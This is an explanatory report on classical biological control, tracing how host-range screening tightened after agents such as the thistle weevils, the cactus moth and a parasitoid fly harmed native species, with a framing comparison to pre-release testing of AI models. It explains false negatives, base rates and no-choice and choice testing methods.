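# How biological control tightened its risk assessment after harm to non-target species, and what the results suggest for testing AI models before release

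## What is classical biological control, and what has to be predicted?

The thesaurus of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) defines classical biological control as the intentional introduction and permanent establishment of a foreign natural enemy for long-term control of a pest or weed. The word "permanent" is important because people who release the enemy don't plan to take it back. Many plants and insects become pests after arriving in a country without the insects, mites and diseases that feed on them at home. Biologists therefore search the pest's home range for an enemy that eats little else, and release it where the pest has become a problem. The released organism is the agent, and the pest or weed it is meant to suppress is the target.

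iBiocontrol, a website for practitioners, dates the use of classical biological control against weeds to the mid-1800s, when scale insects were released against invasive cacti in India. It counts more than 540 agents used against 230 weed species in 97 countries since then. The numbers for insect pests are higher. *Classical biological control against insect pests of trees* (Kenis, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) reports 6,158 introductions of predators and parasitoids (insects whose young grow in or on another insect and kill it) up to 2010. These targeted 588 pests, of which 172 were brought under control. A minority of agents fed on native species. From the 1960s on, biologists and regulators responded with stricter tests before release. Those tests produced decades of predictions that can be compared with what the agents did after release. People who test AI models before release have a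 much shorter record.

### The air potato beetle in Florida

Air potato (*Dioscorea bulbifera*) is a twining vine from Asia and Africa that can reach 20 metres and smothers the plants it climbs. Center and Overholt, in *Air Potato Leaf Beetle (Suggested Common Name), Lilioceris cheni Gressitt and Kimoto*, trace it in Florida to 1905, when Henry Nehrling sent it to the US Department of Agriculture. Nehrling later noted that it might become invasive, and by the 1980s it was growing in thickets across the south and centre of the state. It rarely flowers there and spreads by bulbils, tubers that form on the vine, drop in the cool months and sprout in spring. Hand-pulling and herbicide both work for a while. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) assessed a beetle as an alternative. Its environmental assessment, *Field Release of Lilioceris cheni Gressit & Kimoto*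 (2011), puts herbicide at $1,750 per hectare per year in one heavily infested area, where the vine was still resprouting after three treatments over nearly two years.

Explorers searched Nepal and other parts of Asia for a natural enemy of the vine and found leaf beetles eating it. Nobody could identify the Nepalese beetles to species with the existing keys (Tishechkin, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2011). The 2009 petition for release still called the insect a *Lilioceris* "near *impressa*", but by June 2010 a government taxonomist had identified it as *Lilioceris cheni*.

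Scientists in Florida had meanwhile tested the beetle in quarantine on other plants, 41 species in all according to *Advancements in Mass Rearing the Air Potato Beetle Lilioceris cheni* (Kraus, Murray and colleagues, 2022). Adults with nothing else to eat nibbled at a few other yams, and females laid some eggs on two yams native to Florida. But when the scientists moved eggs onto other yams, the larvae hatched and died without feeding. Larvae grew to adulthood only on air potato. In August 2009, an advisory group of US and Canadian agencies recommended release. APHIS then proposed permits with no special conditions. It had considered a limited release but dropped the idea because nobody had raised an issue that seemed to call for one.

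The first beetles were released in 2012. Overholt, Rayamajhi and colleagues (2016) report in *Release and distribution of Lilioceris cheni* that the total had reached 429,668 by 2015. That autumn they surveyed 113 randomly chosen air potato infestations and found beetle damage at 86% of them. The beetles had travelled 9.5 km on average from the nearest release site, and nearly 67 km in one case. That is about 8.2 km a year, if each population came from the nearest site. Vines with more leaf damage carried fewer bulbils. Because the survey sampled air potato infestations, it measured the beetle's spread and its effect on the weed, but not whether it harmed native yams.

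By the standards of the field this is a success, since practitioners aim to push a weed below the level at which it does real damage and do not expect to eradicate it. But the success is patchy. Kraus and colleagues describe poor establishment in the southern half of Florida, and UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural extension service, notes that the vines there still produce bulbils. In 2021 APHIS approved a second beetle, which feeds on the bulbils. APHIS's assessment of that beetle sets out the steps for any weed agent, from exploration in the weed's area of origin through host-specificity studies to official approval.

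### Why nobody can take an agent back

A land manager who regrets using a herbicide can stop spraying, but beetles that have already been released keep breeding after the supply stops. *L. cheni* completes its life cycle in 28 days, and a female lays more than 1,200 eggs. APHIS puts the hatch rate at nearly 80%, so if half the young are female, each female produces a little under 500 daughters, before any deaths among them. Between 2014 and 2021, one state facility released 366,384 beetles at nearly 7,000 sites in six states, and residents and scientists who had received beetles by post carried out most of the releases. A recall would have to cover those sites and all the land the beetles had since reached, and they spread several kilometres a year.

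Before the first release, APHIS wrote that a release at a single site must count as "equivalent to release over the entire area in which potential hosts occur", so long as the climate suits the insect. It added that if the beetle did move on to other plants, the effects might not be easy to reverse. Agents can also cross national borders. *How SafIs Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019), a global review of weed agents, reports that 67 of the 457 species released on purpose by 2008 had also spread, or travelled by accident, to other countries.

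iBiocontrol lists "irreversible" among the disadvantages of the method, and among the advantages that agents disperse by themselves, even into difficult terrain. These look like the same property. An agent is cheap over the long run because it breeds and travels without help, and it would do so just as well on a plant that nobody wanted it to touch.

"Irreversible" may be slightly too strong, because agents fail to persist in some places. In southern Florida, for example, the air potato beetle may need to be released again every year. But such failures depend on local conditions, which an agency cannot create if it later regrets issuing a permit.

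### What an agent can eat and what it does eat

Before release, someone has to predict what the agent will feed on in a country where it has never lived. Non-target attack means that an agent feeds or develops on a species other than its target in the field. Damage that occurs only in a cage does not count. Hinz and colleagues use a narrower definition in their review, which counts attacks on native plants and on useful ones such as crops and ornamentals, but leaves out cases where the agent attacked only other invasive plants closely related to the target.

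An agent's fundamental host range is the full set of species on which it can feed and develop, as shown by tests in confinement. Its realised host range is the set of species it uses in the field. The realised range tends to be smaller because a free insect has to find a plant, accept it by sight and smell, and arrive in the right season, whereas experimenters put a caged insect directly on the plant.

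One example of the gap comes from South Africa, where researchers wanted to control two invasive nightshades and had three candidate leaf beetles. In the laboratory, all three developed on several native nightshades and on eggplant, which belongs to the same genus. These results alone would have given a regulator good reason to refuse their release. But nobody had recorded the beetles as pests of eggplant in their home range, and this field evidence was an important argument for approving it. One of the three is now abundant and heavily damages its target. Hinz and colleagues know of only one attack by it on another plant, in a private eggplant patch.

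Non-target attack also differs in how long it lasts. Spillover is attack on relatives of the target that stops when the target and the agent decline. The agent may complete its development on these plants, but it cannot maintain a population on them. In sustained attack, the agent can maintain a population on the non-target plant with or without the target, and this is the kind most likely to reduce a whole native population. Hinz and colleagues also distinguish "collateral damage", in which a boom in agent numbers strips the target and the agents then feed on unrelated plants for a few days or weeks. A useful prediction therefore has to cover both whether the agent will feed on a given plant and whether it could maintain a population on that plant alone.

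### Three periods of screening

Popular accounts of biological control often begin with the cane toad in Australia or the mongoose in the Caribbean, both generalist predators that devastated native animals. This report sets them aside because nobody put them through a host-range screen, so they give no evidence on how well such screens work. They also differ in kind from modern agents, which biologists choose because they eat so little besides the target. iBiocontrol excludes them for another reason, maintaining that these releases had nothing to do with true biological control, which relies on rigorous testing for narrow diets. But the toad fits the FAO definition well enough, as a foreign animal that people introduced intentionally and permanently to control a pest. Making rigorous testing part of the definition would also remove many early insect releases from the record, including some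 that did harm.

Hinz and colleagues divide the history of screening weed agents into three periods. Until 1960, researchers either ran no host tests or ran them to make sure an agent would not attack crops. From 1961 to 1990, they tested more close relatives of the weed to find the agent's actual host range, but typically took those relatives from the weed's area of origin. From about 1990, they increasingly tested species native to the place of release.

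The change reflected shifting concerns at least as much as new biological knowledge. Kairo, Cock and Quinlan, who studied how countries use the FAO's code of conduct for such releases, note that people first worried only about economically important species, such as honey bees and silk moths, and later about native plants and animals generally. Laws also changed. Australia passed a Biological Control Act in 1984, and South Africa passed an environmental statute in 1989. The United States had its National Environmental Policy Act from 1970, though Hinz and colleagues date its practical effect on biological control to the 1990s.

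These dates are approximate. iBiocontrol's account of the United States traces the shift towards native plants to the Endangered Species Act of 1973, well before 1990. The two accounts can both be right, because a legal duty can take a long time to change how quarantine laboratories work. A release date is therefore only a rough guide to the tests done beforehand. *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a weevil that later attacked native thistles in North America, was tested in the 1960s, when nobody required native species on the test list.

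The test list for the air potato beetle reflects these changes. It included sugarcane, banana and several cultivated yams, and a researcher in the 1950s, concerned mainly with crops, might have tested only those. A researcher in the 1970s would probably have added more wild yams from Asia. Testing the two yams native to Florida, which APHIS considered the plants at highest risk, is typical of the third period.

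### Two screens and four outcomes

Host-range testing is used to predict what an agent will attack. Other screens are used to predict whether a plant proposed for import will become a weed. The best-known is Australia's Weed Risk Assessment (WRA), a questionnaire that produces a score and a recommendation to accept the plant, evaluate it further or reject it. Air potato has raised both questions. In 1905 the question was whether the vine would become a weed, and no such questionnaire existed. A century later it was what the beetle would attack, and answering it took years of work in quarantine. The result of a host-range test applies to one agent paired with one plant, whereas a WRA result applies to a plant species as a whole.

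A yes-or-no screen has four possible outcomes. As an invented example, suppose importers propose 1,000 plants, of which 50 would become weeds if the authorities let them in. The base rate, meaning the share of screened cases that would turn out harmful, is then 5%. Suppose also that the screen flags 90% of the future weeds and mistakenly flags 10% of the harmless plants.

| | Would become a weed | Would stay harmless | Total |
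|---|---|---|---|
| **Screen flags the plant** | 45 (correct) | 95 (false positives) | 140 |
| **Screen clears the plant** | 5 (false negatives) | 855 (correct) | 860 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a species or import that the screen clears but that later proves harmed or harmful. A false positive is one that the screen flags although no harm would have followed. The screen in the table is a good one, but about two thirds of the plants it flags are harmless because harmless plants greatly outnumber harmful ones. If the base rate were 20%, about 69% of the plants it flags would be harmful, up from 32%. The true base rate for plants is probably low, since Hinz and colleagues note that only a very small percentage of the foreign species that establish in the wild become invasive.

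The base rate matters just as much for judging the plants that the screen clears. Of those 860 plants, 99.4% turn out to be harmless, but an official who approved all 1,000 without screening them would be right 95% of the time.

The top row of the table is very hard to fill in, because once the authorities refuse a plant or an agent, nobody finds out what it would have done. Most false positives therefore go undetected, whereas false negatives turn up in the field. The table also leaves out plants that nobody tested, such as the native plants missing from the crop tests of the 1950s. Hinz and colleagues accordingly use "false negative" only for plants that researchers had tested and judged safe. Under that definition, a screen can have very few false negatives and still let a lot of harm through if its list of test plants is too short.

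## Which releases harmed native species, and what was known beforehand?

When an agent harms a native species, the fault may lie in tests that wrongly indicated the species was safe. It may also lie with officials who had good reason to expect the attack and released the agent anyway, usually because they gave the species little weight. Leaving a species off the test list can be either kind of failure, since it may be an oversight or a judgment that the species doesn't matter.

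### The thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus*

Musk thistle (*Carduus nutans*) is a spiny Eurasian plant that takes over pastures in North America. Livestock avoid it, and it spreads only by seed. In the early 1960s biologists surveyed the insects found on it in Europe, and in 1964 they picked a weevil, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, as their first candidate for controlling it. The weevil lays its eggs on thistle flower heads, and the larvae burrow in and eat the tissue where the seeds form. North America has no native *Carduus*, but it has more than 90 native thistles in the closely related genus *Cirsium*.

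Biologists knew before the release that the weevil used other thistles besides musk thistle. *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles' Heel of Biological Control?* (Louda, Pemberton and colleagues, 2003) sets out the evidence in a review of ten projects whose effects on non-target species had been measured. In the field in Europe, the weevil used seven of nine *Carduus* species, four of 17 *Cirsium* species and two thistles from other genera. In no-choice tests, which confine the insect with a single non-target plant species, adults fed on 12 of 16 European thistles. In choice tests, which offer the target alongside other plants, they preferred musk thistle leaves to those of nine of 11 other thistles. The weevil also bred on all four European species tested for breeding, two *Carduus* and two *Cirsium*, though the adults that emerged from *Cirsium* were 10% smaller than their parents from musk thistle.

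The programme included only one North American species, wavyleaf thistle (*C. undulatum*). Adults ate its leaves inconsistently, and the breeding test left it out.

The scientists expected no major harm to native thistles. They reasoned that the weevil generally preferred musk thistle to *Cirsium*, that its larvae died more often on *Cirsium*, and that native thistles grew too sparsely to be much of a resource. Some ranchers considered any damage to native thistles a bonus. Outsiders would have had trouble checking the scientists' argument. Arnett and Louda (2002), in *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk*, note that the results remained in unpublished reports until the entomologists Zwölfer and Harris published a synthesis in 1984.

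Canada released the weevil in 1968 and the United States in 1969. Land managers then moved it freely between states until August 2000, when APHIS took it off the list of insects preapproved for such moves.

Reports of the weevil on native thistles came early. In Montana in the 1970s, the entomologist Rees found its eggs on 98–99% of musk thistles and on 22–41% of the wavyleaf thistles growing among them. Surveys in California found it developing in 17 native species, three of them rare. Weevils from some of these plants were larger than weevils from *Carduus*, the opposite of the laboratory result. By 2001 the weevil had been recorded on 22 native species in North America.

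Zwölfer and Harris, writing in 1984 with the first field results, thought it "unlikely that the native thistles will be adopted as a prime host". But they conceded that it was hard to present "a convincing argument that the native thistle will not be damaged" (quoted in Louda 1998, *Population Growth of Rhinocyllus conicus*). They relied instead on the observation that the effects in Canada had so far been negligible.

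#### Counting weevils in Nebraska

An insect can use a plant without reducing the plant's numbers, so these records did not show harm to any population. Evidence of such harm came from Nebraska, where ecologists had been studying the insects in the flower heads of Platte thistle (*C. canescens*) since 1977. Platte thistle grows mainly in the Sandhills, a region of grass-covered dunes, and each plant flowers once and dies. Experiments there had already shown that native insects ate enough seed to keep the thistle's numbers down, so any further loss of seed should mean fewer plants.

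Louda sampled Platte and wavyleaf thistles from 1990 to 1996 at two nature reserves 330 km apart. Each year she followed 10 to 42 Platte thistles per reserve and dissected their flower heads. Nobody had found the weevil on these plants in 16 years of observations. It appeared at both reserves in 1993, about 20 years after its introduction to the state, and its numbers on Platte thistle then grew roughly exponentially.

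Louda and colleagues reported the weevil's spread and the loss of seed in *Science* in 1997. By 1996 the weevil had cut Platte thistle's seed production by 86%, on top of the losses to native insects, and plant density in the study plots then fell sharply. *Occurrence of Trichosirocalus horridus* (Takahashi, Louda and colleagues, 2009) cites a later analysis which found that the weevil was contributing to the decline, which seems more accurate than saying it caused the whole decline. Some attacked thistles fare better. For example, one population of *C. ownbeyi*, a rare thistle of the Colorado, Utah and Wyoming borderlands, stayed stable over eight years despite weevil damage to its flowers.

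The weevil's preference for musk thistle did not protect Platte thistle, partly because both reserves were far from any dense stands of musk thistle, and the preference makes little difference where musk thistle is absent. Louda's most likely explanation for why wavyleaf thistle, another native species, carried far fewer weevils than Platte thistle is timing. Platte thistle forms its flower heads at about the same time as musk thistle, when the weevils are laying eggs, while wavyleaf thistle forms them three to four weeks later. Even a thorough test of wavyleaf thistle in the 1960s might therefore have led researchers to conclude wrongly that Platte thistle was safe.

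#### Had the weevil changed?

The weevil might also have evolved to accept native plants since the 1960s, so the original tests could have been right at the time. Arnett and Louda tested this with weevils that had lived in North America for 28 generations. They put two mating pairs into each of 32 cages with one branch of Platte thistle and one of musk thistle, matched by the number and size of their flower heads. The weevils laid eggs on musk thistle in 93% of the cages and on Platte thistle in 68%, and they laid significantly more eggs on musk thistle. The plant the weevils had come from made no difference.

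In a second experiment, outdoors, larvae on musk thistle were heavier after six weeks, but the adults' final weights did not differ significantly. Larvae on Platte thistle grew better if their parents had also come from Platte thistle, a hint of change, but the overall ranking was the same as in the 1960s. Arnett and Louda concluded that the original tests had predicted that the weevil would accept native thistles, but not how heavily it would attack them.

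Reviewers who re-examined the published data in 2001 were more critical of the programme and concluded that more had been known than people generally realise. The early data already suggested that native thistles would be acceptable hosts, which was reason enough to run more tests before the release. Nobody ran them, because effects on native thistles were not a major concern of the programme. Scientists instead inferred that any feeding would be slight. The reviewers did not claim that the early data could have shown how large the damage would be, since the studies needed to estimate it were missing.

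The weevil may also endanger Pitcher's thistle (*C. pitcheri*), which grows on dunes around the Great Lakes, is closely related to Platte thistle, and is listed as threatened by the US government. Louda, Rand and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of ecological risk to populations of a threatened plant*, found that weevils in the laboratory showed no significant preference between Pitcher's thistle and musk thistle. In a garden, weevils found Pitcher's thistles unaided and bred on them.

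The researchers then put the likely damage into a population model to estimate λ, the factor by which the population changes each year. Without the weevil, λ was 0.9897, so the population was already shrinking by about 1% a year. At that rate it would halve in 67 years (ln 2 ÷ (−ln λ)). If the weevil laid eggs on Pitcher's thistle at the rate seen on Platte thistle, λ would drop to 0.8686 and the halving time to 4.9 years. The researchers made this projection before anyone knew what the weevil would do to the plant in the wild. The Chicago Botanic Garden has since reported the weevil on Pitcher's thistle at Indiana Dunes State Park.

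### *Larinus carlinae*, which did go through tests on native thistles

Some practitioners replied that *R. conicus* was an isolated case. Louda and O'Brien (2002) gave a second European weevil, now called *Larinus carlinae*, as a counterexample in *Unexpected ecological effects of distributing the exotic weevil, Larinus planus (F.)*. Its target was Canada thistle (*Cirsium arvense*), also a Eurasian weed despite its name.

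Biologists considered this weevil in the 1960s but rejected it because it accepted all six European *Cirsium* species they offered, and weevils of its genus had broader diets than *R. conicus*. Nobody officially introduced it to North America, but it arrived by accident, and the earliest records in the eastern United States date from 1968.

Around 1989 the entomologist McClay tested the weevil again for possible release in Canada. His tests were much closer to modern practice and included five native thistles. Adults seemed to eat less of the native species than of Canada thistle, though Louda and colleagues note that the difference was not statistically significant. The weevils laid eggs on two native species, which supported some larval development, but no new adults emerged. McClay concluded that the weevil was "unlikely to form significant populations" on native thistles and that agencies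 should consider spreading it. In a later chapter, *Canada Thistle*, McClay explains that the tests had suggested that small-flowered thistles were the better hosts, and that native species generally have larger flower heads.

Canada approved the weevil. In the United States it spread with little review, although accounts differ on permits. Dodge (2005), in *Ecological Effects of the Biocontrol Insects, Larinus planus and Rhinocyllus conicus*, writes that moving the weevil required no permit because it had first arrived by accident. Louda and colleagues write that officials apparently did issue permits, but without a formal evaluation by the government's technical advisory group. Land managers released the weevil in at least 11 western states and provinces, including in at least six national parks.

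Two of these releases, totalling 500 weevils, took place in Gunnison National Forest in Colorado in 1992 and 1993. Louda and O'Brien later sampled three stands of Canada thistle, two of them only 100 metres from the release site. They dissected 375 flower heads and found no sign that the weevil had fed or developed in any of them.

Louda and O'Brien did find the weevil on Tracy's thistle, an uncommon native plant with large flower heads. In the two stands they sampled, insects had damaged about three quarters of the main flower heads. In one stand, seed production in these heads was down 98%, to 1.3 viable seeds per head, and they attributed a 59% loss in total seed production to the weevil. Tracy's thistle is a variety of wavyleaf thistle, one of the five species McClay had tested, so this counts as a false negative even under the strict definition that Hinz and colleagues use.

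To check whether the findings from two stands in one part of Colorado held more widely, Dodge surveyed 72 release sites in nine states between 2001 and 2004. He found *L. carlinae* on four kinds of native thistle, at 67% of the sites where it had established on Canada thistle. He also found *R. conicus* at 92% of the sites, although he had chosen them because *L. carlinae* had been released there. Plants that hosted the weevils produced less than half the normal amount of seed. When he kept the weevils off some plants, the results strongly suggested that the loss of seed also led to fewer seedlings.

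*L. carlinae* has also reached Pitcher's thistle. Havens, Jolls and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of a non-native biocontrol weevil, Larinus planus, and other emerging threats*, estimated that it lowers the growth rate of the populations they modelled by 10–12%, shortening the expected time to extinction from 24 years to 13 for a Michigan population and from eight to five for one in Indiana. In the model, both populations were heading for extinction even without the weevil, which speeds up a decline that has other causes.

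McClay accepted the Colorado finding and wrote that spreading the weevil poses a greater risk to native species than people had believed. iBiocontrol now lists the weevil as approved in Canada but not in the United States.

### The cactus moth in the Caribbean and Florida

*Cactoblastis cactorum* is an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat prickly pear cacti (*Opuntia*). Australia has no native prickly pears, and the moth quickly controlled the invasive ones there after its release in 1926. Louda and colleagues know of no harm to other plants in any country without native prickly pears.

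Biologists knew fairly well what the moth could eat. Field studies in the Americas showed that it completed its development on every prickly pear except one. In no-choice tests it sometimes fed on plants other than cacti but could not develop on them. These results were broadly right. They were reassuring for Australia, but they should have been a warning in the Caribbean, where many prickly pears are native.

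The moth was introduced to Nevis in 1957 to control native prickly pears that had become weeds. By 1960 one native shrub and several taller species had become less dense. These native cacti were the intended target, so the damage did not count as non-target attack. Nobody considered the effects on conservation at the time or studied them afterwards. The moth later spread through the Caribbean.

In the 1960s, the United States decided against releasing the moth on the mainland because officials were worried about Mexico's commercial prickly pears and about the wild ones that livestock and wildlife depend on. But the moth turned up in Florida in 1989, and nobody knows how it got there.

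The moth now develops on five of the six Florida prickly pears that researchers have examined, and in later laboratory tests it could complete its development on all six. In one study it damaged up to 90% of the plants of a common species, *O. stricta*, and 15% of the monitored plants died. It has also hindered attempts to restore a rare cactus, *O. corallicola*, that had already lost much of its habitat. By 1999 the moth had reached southern Georgia. Louda and colleagues warned that *O. stricta*, which grows all around the Gulf of Mexico, could let the moth spread to the many native prickly pears of Mexico and the American Southwest.

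They also wrote that the moth's overall effect on non-target cacti was unknown. They thought it had probably done serious damage to some Caribbean species, but they inferred this partly from how well it had worked on Nevis.

### A fly and a snail that nobody screened

As with the cane toad, nobody ran a host-range screen on the fly *Compsilura concinnata* or the snail *Euglandina rosea*. Both cases show how little weight officials once gave to native animals.

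*C. concinnata* is a European parasitoid of caterpillars. The US government introduced it in 1906 against the gypsy moth, which was stripping trees across New England. Elkinton and Boettner write in *The Effects of Compsilura concinnata, an Introduced Generalist Tachinid, on Non-Target Species* that the people who distributed the fly knew well that it attacked many species and were not very concerned. Many entomologists of the time considered a broad diet an advantage, because native caterpillars could sustain the fly when gypsy moths were scarce and might be pests themselves. Efforts to release it elsewhere in the country continued for much of the 20th century. Scientists have now reared it from at least 180 species of moths, butterflies and sawflies.

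The fly has several generations a year, but gypsy moth caterpillars are only around for the first. Later generations need other caterpillars, and in late summer few are available except those of the giant silk moths, which are some of the largest and showiest moths in North America. Collectors had noticed that these moths were becoming rarer in the Northeast.

In a study published in 2000, Boettner, Elkinton and a third researcher tested whether the fly could be responsible. They put 500 newly hatched cecropia moth caterpillars on 100 cherry trees in a Massachusetts forest, five to a tree. None survived to pupate. To find out what was killing them, the researchers placed three more batches of 100 caterpillars outdoors for about a week each, one batch for each of the first three larval stages, and then reared the survivors indoors. The fly killed 13% of the first batch, 27.5% of the second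 and 70% of the third. At these rates, about 19% of caterpillars (0.87 × 0.725 × 0.30) would escape the fly through all three stages, and it would kill the other 81%.

The team also found the fly in 67% of 117 promethea moth caterpillars they placed outdoors, and in 36% of 50 wild caterpillars of the buck moth, which is listed as threatened. Elkinton and Boettner consider the fly the most likely cause of the silk moths' decline in the Northeast. They argue that insecticide spraying was too limited and ended too long ago to explain the decline. Some people blame street lights, but they argue that these are also common in regions where the moths have not declined.

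The evidence that the fly caused a decline in the moths is weaker than the evidence that it attacks them heavily. *Fly may be depleting U.S. giant silk moths*, in Science News, called the 2000 paper controversial and noted that nobody had completely surveyed the moths. The comparison with the past relies on collectors' anecdotes. Placing five caterpillars on each tree in the experiment may also have attracted more flies than usual. When Boettner and Elkinton repeated the experiment with another silk moth, using one caterpillar per tree, attack rates were lower but still very high.

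In *Parasitism of Native Luna Moths, Actias luna* (2003), Kellogg and colleagues found the fly in 0% to 62% of the luna moth caterpillars they recovered in Virginia, depending on the caterpillars' stage, yet silk moth populations in the area were robust. Another parasitoid was attacking the fly there, at rates of 47% in one generation and 16% in the other. Elkinton and Boettner have not seen that parasitoid in Massachusetts, which might explain some of the difference between the two states.

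The fly doesn't seem to have done much to control the gypsy moth either. In a ten-year study of natural gypsy moth populations, it never killed more than 20% of the moths. It killed a much larger share in small experimental outbreaks, so it may help suppress outbreaks that are just starting.

The rosy wolf snail, *Euglandina rosea*, is a predator from the southeastern United States. Officials introduced it to Hawaii in 1955 and to French Polynesia in the 1970s to eat the giant African snail, a crop pest. It also eats many other snails. On the island of Moorea, the native *Partula* tree snails disappeared from the wild within about ten years of the predator's arrival in 1977. Biologists had studied these tree snails for decades, so they noticed the loss.

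### Failed tests and failed decisions

| Agent | What people knew before release | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| *R. conicus* | It bred on European relatives of the native thistles | Tests covered too few species, and native thistles got little weight |
| *L. carlinae* | Two native thistles received eggs, but no adults emerged | The tests misled, and US review was thin |
| *C. cactorum* (Caribbean) | It could develop on almost any prickly pear | Officials accepted a known risk |
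| *C. concinnata* | It attacked many kinds of caterpillar | Nobody ran a test, and officials accepted a known risk |
| *E. rosea* | It was a predator of snails | Nobody ran a host-range test |

Only *L. carlinae* is a clear case in which tests on the right plants led to the wrong conclusion. Those tests had shown that the weevil accepted native thistles to some degree, but assessors misjudged how much it would use them in the field. Better laboratory methods would have made no difference for the cactus moth and the fly, because the people in charge already knew that both had broad diets.

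A longer test list would probably have shown that *R. conicus* could breed on native thistles, but in 1968 this might not have stopped its release. The biologists choosing insects to control musk thistle counted it as an advantage if an insect attacked several kinds of thistle, and ruled out only known crop pests. By the early 1980s, concern about non-target plants had grown enough that officials refused to approve two other thistle beetles. They approved one of the two in the 1990s, after it left North American thistles alone in field tests in Italy.

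Whether a decision counts as a failure also depends on what one thinks it was for. *R. conicus* gave excellent control of musk thistle in Virginia, and a rancher who saw native thistles as weeds would have had little to regret. The people who approved the release could reasonably say they had protected the plants their employers cared about. The decision failed by later standards, which value native plants for their own sake. But some of the reasoning was weak even by the standards of the 1960s, because the scientists made a prediction about native thistles with almost no data on them.

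### Were these isolated cases?

The critics' concerns went beyond any one agent. In 1991 the entomologist Francis Howarth argued that the scarcity of known harm did not show that biological control was safe. "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", he wrote. The ecologists Daniel Simberloff and Peter Stiling similarly complained in 1996 that there was little research on non-target effects. Ecologists who shared these concerns also worried that agents could not be recalled, that they might adapt to new hosts, and that nobody could predict how a new species would behave in a complex community.

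Practitioners replied that the usual alternative is to keep spraying, which leaves chemical residues. Several reviewers in the 1990s judged the method generally safe.

Howarth's point has held up fairly well. Takahashi and colleagues note that the evidence on both *R. conicus* and *L. carlinae* came from chance observations by ecologists, not from planned post-release monitoring. If nobody had been dissecting Platte thistles since 1977, the weevil's arrival in the Sandhills might have gone unnoticed, and there would have been no earlier seed counts for comparison. There was no such baseline for silk moths, which is a large part of why the argument about *C. concinnata* is still hard to settle.

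The "isolated case" reply looks weak after *L. carlinae*. Takahashi and colleagues found a third thistle weevil, *Trichosirocalus horridus*, on native tall thistle in Nebraska. It had been released in 1974 against Eurasian thistles. They had expected to find it mostly on an exotic thistle growing nearby, with some spillover onto the native one. In most of their comparisons it was at least as common on the native thistle, but they did not measure whether it reduced that plant's numbers.

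The three thistle weevil cases all come from North America, so they are not independent evidence about biological control in general. North America has an unusually large number of native thistles closely related to the weeds, and the biologists who chose the early agents were looking for insects that ate several kinds of thistle. An agent released against a weed with no native relatives would have far fewer other plants to attack. Louda and colleagues say that their ten cases are not a random sample and cannot show how often agents attack other species. Measuring that would require counting all the agents, including those that caused no harm.

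## How is an agent's host range tested before release?

To screen an insect for weed control, researchers record what it eats in its native range, list the plants to test, and cage it with each plant alone (a no-choice test) and then with several together (a choice test). If permits and money allow, they sometimes also grow the test plants outdoors where the insect lives. Each kind of test can give misleading results for different reasons, so most programmes combine several. For a beetle that might control Chilean flame creeper in New Zealand, *Host range testing for Chilean flame creeper beetle Blaptea elguetai*, from the New Zealand environmental institute Landcare Research, reports no-choice tests on adults and larvae, plus surveys of other plants in Chile.

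### Records from the native range

Researchers begin with published host records and museum specimens, then search the weed's native range and check the plants growing around it for the insect. Unlike caged insects, those in the field are free to go elsewhere, which makes their choice of plants more informative. The main weakness of these surveys is that the plants of most concern may not grow in that range. For example, researchers in Europe could not have found *R. conicus* on Platte thistle, which is native to North America.

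Test results can also depend on where researchers collect the insect. New Zealand researchers tested gorse pod moths (*Cydia succedana*) from England and found them highly specific in no-choice tests, but the programme released moths from Portugal as well. The moth now attacks bird's-foot trefoil and other introduced legumes in New Zealand. Later tests showed that Portuguese moths have a broader host range than English ones, so the original results were accurate only for the English part of the release.

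### Choosing the test plants

No laboratory can test every plant species in a region, so in 1974 the entomologist Wapshere proposed the centrifugal phylogenetic method for choosing which ones to test. Researchers start with the weed's closest relatives, usually other species in its genus, and then work outward to the wider family and beyond. The reasoning is that related plants tend to share the chemistry and structure that plant-eating insects depend on, so an insect that refuses the weed's close relatives will probably refuse distant ones too. Among candidate insects for controlling Brazilian peppertree, use of other plants did fall steeply with genetic distance from the weed, at least for the insects that researchers went on to recommend.

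Priorities within the list depend on what people value. In Florida, threatened and endangered native plants are the main concern, followed by other native plants and economically important plants, according to *Phylogenetics informs host range testing for Acacia auriculiformis in Florida*.

Despite its name, Wapshere's method relied on traditional plant classification, which grouped plants by similarity and did not always reflect descent. It also added unrelated "safeguard" species to the test list. Briese (2005), in *Translating host-specificity test results into the real world*, argued for updating the method with newer knowledge of how plants are related and how insects choose hosts. Taylor and Dhileepan, in *Implications of the changing phylogenetic relationships of Acacia s.l*, describe the updated version. Researchers now use family trees, increasingly built from DNA, to determine how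 plants are related. They also consider whether the agent and the plant would ever meet, and they leave out the safeguard species. They try to find the limits of the agent's host range, whereas earlier researchers checked whether each plant was safe.

The change can alter a test list considerably. Prickly acacia, a thorny tree from Africa and Asia, infests more than 7 million hectares of grassland in western Queensland. Botanists used to place it in *Acacia*, a genus with over 1,000 native Australian species, which made it a very difficult target. DNA studies have since moved it to *Vachellia*, which has only nine native Australian species. Its next closest relatives are a group of mimosa-like plants, and the Australian acacias are more distant. Taylor and Dhileepan drew up a new list of 46 species, shorter than earlier ones, which includes five *Vachellia* and six of the mimosa group but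 still has 26 acacias. Taylor and Dhileepan attribute the list's length to regulators, who they say are slower to accept advances in the science.

Researchers are still working on these lists of test plants. Botanists at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have proposed one for fireweed, an invasive daisy, and the agency's *Phylogenetics supporting biocontrol research* mentions that they discovered a new genus of daisies during the work. The choice of test plants matters, because Hinz and colleagues found that most unpredicted attacks by weed agents were on plants that nobody had tested.

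### No-choice tests

Researchers run no-choice tests on both larvae and adults. They place newly hatched larvae on a test plant with nothing else to eat and count how many reach adulthood, and they cage adult females with the plant and count the eggs. They follow the larvae to adulthood because some that feed never finish developing. In *Validating the New Zealand Biocontrol Risk Model for Australia*, Steel, Rahmani and colleagues describe a beetle released against alligator weed. Its larvae feed on a native Australian relative of the weed but cannot pupate on it because the plant's stems are not hollow.

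In *To release or not to release*, a talk on Landcare Research's work, Paynter says larval no-choice tests are about 100% reliable for establishing the fundamental host range. Their typical error in predicting field attack is the false positive. The ragwort flea beetle could develop on a native New Zealand groundsel in the laboratory, but surveys have found no attack on the groundsel since New Zealand released the beetle in 1983. If officials had relied on the no-choice result alone, they would have blocked what Paynter calls a highly successful programme.

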